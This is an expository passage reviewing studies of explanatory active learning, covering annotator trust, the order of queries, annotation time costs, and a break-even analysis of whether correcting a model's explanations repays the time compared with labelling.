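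With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effect, so explanations without feedback were the worst combination. With the better classifier, frustration was generally low, but people who had to name useful words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback.

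Many people also misunderstood how the classifier learns. In the first experiment, 53% of those who could not give feedback expected the classifier to correct an earlier mistake anyway. Annotators who believe a model corrects itself may see less reason to report its mistakes.

The researchers used the feedback from the first experiment to update the weaker classifier. Labels raised its accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, to 83.6%, and words raised it by 9.7 points, to 86.2%. Accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points between feedback from people who had seen explanations and feedback from people who hadn't. People who saw explanations chose the classifier's own top words more often (28% of their choices, compared with 21%), which may be mild anchoring.

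So explanations changed how people felt about the classifier but didn't make their feedback more useful. The task may partly explain this, because most people can think of hockey words without help and the emails had no planted shortcut. When a model relies on a shortcut such as a watermark, annotators can't object to it unless they know the model is using it.

### The order of the queries

The learner's queries determine the order in which an annotator sees good and bad explanations, and earlier studies disagreed about whether this order matters. Pesenti and colleagues describe an experiment by Nourani and others (2021) in which people who saw correct answers first relied on the model too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw errors first underestimated the model. Participants in that experiment chose which instances to inspect and couldn't correct anything. Honeycutt and others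 (2020) let people make corrections and found no effect of order, although correcting the model lowered their trust in it.

Pesenti and colleagues designed their two experiments to resemble explanatory active learning more closely. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed which part of the picture had led a fictitious classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. Every photograph contained a face, so the label was always right and only the reason could be wrong.

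In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs. Three groups saw the same photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

The order barely affected the quality of the corrections. On average, people's boxes covered 76% of the face in the groups with rising and falling accuracy and 75% in the constant group. The order had one small effect on agreement with the classifier, when its box was wrong and the face was hard to find. In those cases, the boxes of people who had seen many errors early overlapped the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Placing every box exactly on the face would have given an overlap of 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face and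 the other half missed it. Early errors therefore seem to have made people slightly less reliant on the classifier. They did not affect trust, which averaged between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7 in all three groups.

The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, the classifier's accuracy was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that the classifier had been updated, and gave all groups the same second session, in which its accuracy was 60%. Corrections in that session averaged 78% for quality in every group, and neither agreement nor trust differed significantly between groups. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update. That would suit explanatory active learning, in which the model changes repeatedly.

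These results suggest that designers can choose a selection rule mainly for the faults it exposes, without worrying much about the impression its order creates. A learner that selects queries in batches can shuffle each batch, which should remove most of the remaining order effect within a session. But a selection rule also determines which instances people see, and the first experiment held those constant, so it did not test their effect.

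The difficulty of the instances mattered much more than their order. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in difficult ones. Uncertainty sampling tends to make queries harder as the model improves. In the census study, workers who saw only the records labelled 66.7% of the early model's queries correctly, but 54.2% of the later model's. Selecting confident predictions might therefore give annotators easier judgements as well as more shortcuts to find, but these experiments didn't test that. Ghai and colleagues recommend that selection rules also take into account how easy an explanation is to judge and whether it repeats one the annotator has already seen.

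### How long labels and corrections take

Joshi and colleagues measured how long 178 online workers took to annotate 200 short film reviews. Some workers labelled a review as positive or negative, some received the correct label and highlighted the words that supported it, and some both labelled and highlighted. Three people annotated each review.

| Task | Average time per review | Time relative to a label |
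|---|---|---|
| Label | 141 seconds | 1.00 |
| Highlights, with the label given | 110 seconds | 0.78 |
| Label and highlights | 263 seconds | 1.87 |

The times seem long for such short texts. The researchers paid 25 cents per label, which covers only 56 seconds at their minimum rate of $16 an hour. The ratios are probably more reliable than the times, and the last ratio is close to the one Zaidan and colleagues found. Workers highlighted more consistently when they were given the label (an overlap of 0.78 between workers) than when they chose it themselves (0.66).

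These workers highlighted words from scratch and never saw a model's explanation. Deleting a wrong word from a list of eight should take less time, though the annotator first has to understand the explanation. In the face experiments, people confirmed or moved a box within six seconds. How long a correction takes therefore depends heavily on its format and on how obvious the right reason is.

To measure how much annotation time improves a model, Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled reviews and added as many annotations as people could produce in a given time. Annotations that included a label were for new reviews, while those with only highlights were for reviews that already had labels. The researchers chose the reviews at random. The table shows accuracy on held-out reviews from the same collection (SST) and the score on the contrast sets of edited reviews.

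| Annotation time | SST, labels | SST, highlights | SST, both | Contrast sets, labels | Contrast sets, highlights | Contrast sets, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 10 minutes | 91.1% | 91.5% | 90.7% | 68.2% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| 5 hours | 91.6% | 90.9% | 91.3% | 71.6% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| 24 hours | 92.4% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
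| 48 hours | 92.7% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

On SST, 24 hours of annotation raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points per hour for labels alone, 0.04 for labels with highlights, and 0.01 for highlights alone. On the contrast sets, 48 hours of annotation raised accuracy by 0.11 points per hour for labels alone and 0.14 for labels with highlights. The results for highlights alone are identical at 24 and 48 hours. Highlighting all 1,000 original reviews would take only about 31 hours, so annotators could not use the full 48-hour budget.

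Joshi and colleagues conclude that highlighting works better than labelling for small budgets. They estimate from tests on other review collections that 30 minutes of highlighting helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling. But 30 minutes is enough time to highlight only 16 reviews, and the results for small budgets are very noisy. In the table, ten minutes of labelling added just four reviews to the original 1,000, yet the contrast-set score fell by 3.6 points. Four correct labels are very unlikely to have caused that drop, so a two-point gain from five highlighted reviews is weak evidence too.

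### When a correction repays its time

Asking for corrections is a good use of annotators' time if, on average, a correction improves the model at least as much per second as a label does. If every query leads to a correction and the labels are already known, a correction needs to improve the model only 0.78 times as much as a label does.

In practice, many queries will show a sound explanation, and the annotator will have nothing to correct. If a share $p$ of queries leads to a correction, and checking a sound explanation takes as long as correcting a bad one, the condition is

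$$\frac{p\,v_C}{t_C} \ge \frac{v_L}{t_L} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{v_C}{v_L} \ge \frac{t_C}{p\,t_L} = \frac{0.78}{p}.$$

If an annotator checks the PASCAL VOC horse pictures at random and corrects only the 20% that carry the source tag, $p$ is 0.2, and each correction must be worth about 3.9 labels. A selection rule that raises $p$ to 0.8 lowers this threshold to about one label. If a shortcut appears in only one query out of a hundred, each correction must be worth 78 labels. The true thresholds should be lower, because checking a sound explanation is probably quicker than correcting a bad one.

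If the pool has no labels, the annotator has to label each instance anyway, and the highlights add 122 seconds. The correction must then be worth $0.87/p$ labels in addition to the label itself. Corrections should also be compared with well-chosen labels. If uncertainty sampling makes each label twice as useful as a random one, a correction must be worth twice as many random labels to break even.

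The film review results fell short of the threshold on SST but exceeded it on the contrast sets. On SST, in 24 hours, 783 highlighted reviews raised accuracy by 0.24 points, while 615 new labels raised it by 1.42 points. Each highlighted review therefore brought about 0.13 times the gain of a new label, about a sixth of the 0.78 threshold. On the contrast sets, over 48 hours, a review with both a label and highlights brought about 2.4 times the gain of a label alone, more than the 1.87 times needed to make up for the extra time it took.

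The difference is plausible because highlights are meant to improve the model's reasons, which ordinary test accuracy measures poorly. But the starting model's contrast-set score had a standard deviation of nearly seven points across three training runs, so the figure of 2.4 is very rough.

Choosing which reviews to highlight could make corrections more valuable. The selection that did best on the contrast sets was the 5% of reviews with the lowest importance scores. Highlighting those would take about 11 hours at 110 seconds each. Highlighting the whole training set would take more than 200 hours, and it produced almost the same contrast-set score.

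A correction that applies to the whole dataset can take far less work. Joshi and colleagues replaced individual highlights with two existing lists of sentiment words, treating any listed word as relevant. This needed no work on individual reviews, and the contrast-set score was 83.5%, compared with 81.5% for individual highlights. On the functional tests, however, only the individual highlights improved on labels alone.

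Hate speech classifiers often treat words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as signs of hate. To correct this known shortcut, the researchers also marked a list of such words as irrelevant in every training text, which took little effort. They then measured how far the rate of false alarms for each group differed from the overall rate, and added up the differences. The total was 1.11 without the correction. It fell to 0.56 with a penalty that only required relevant words to score higher than irrelevant ones, but rose to between 1.39 and 2.18 with the four other penalties they tried.
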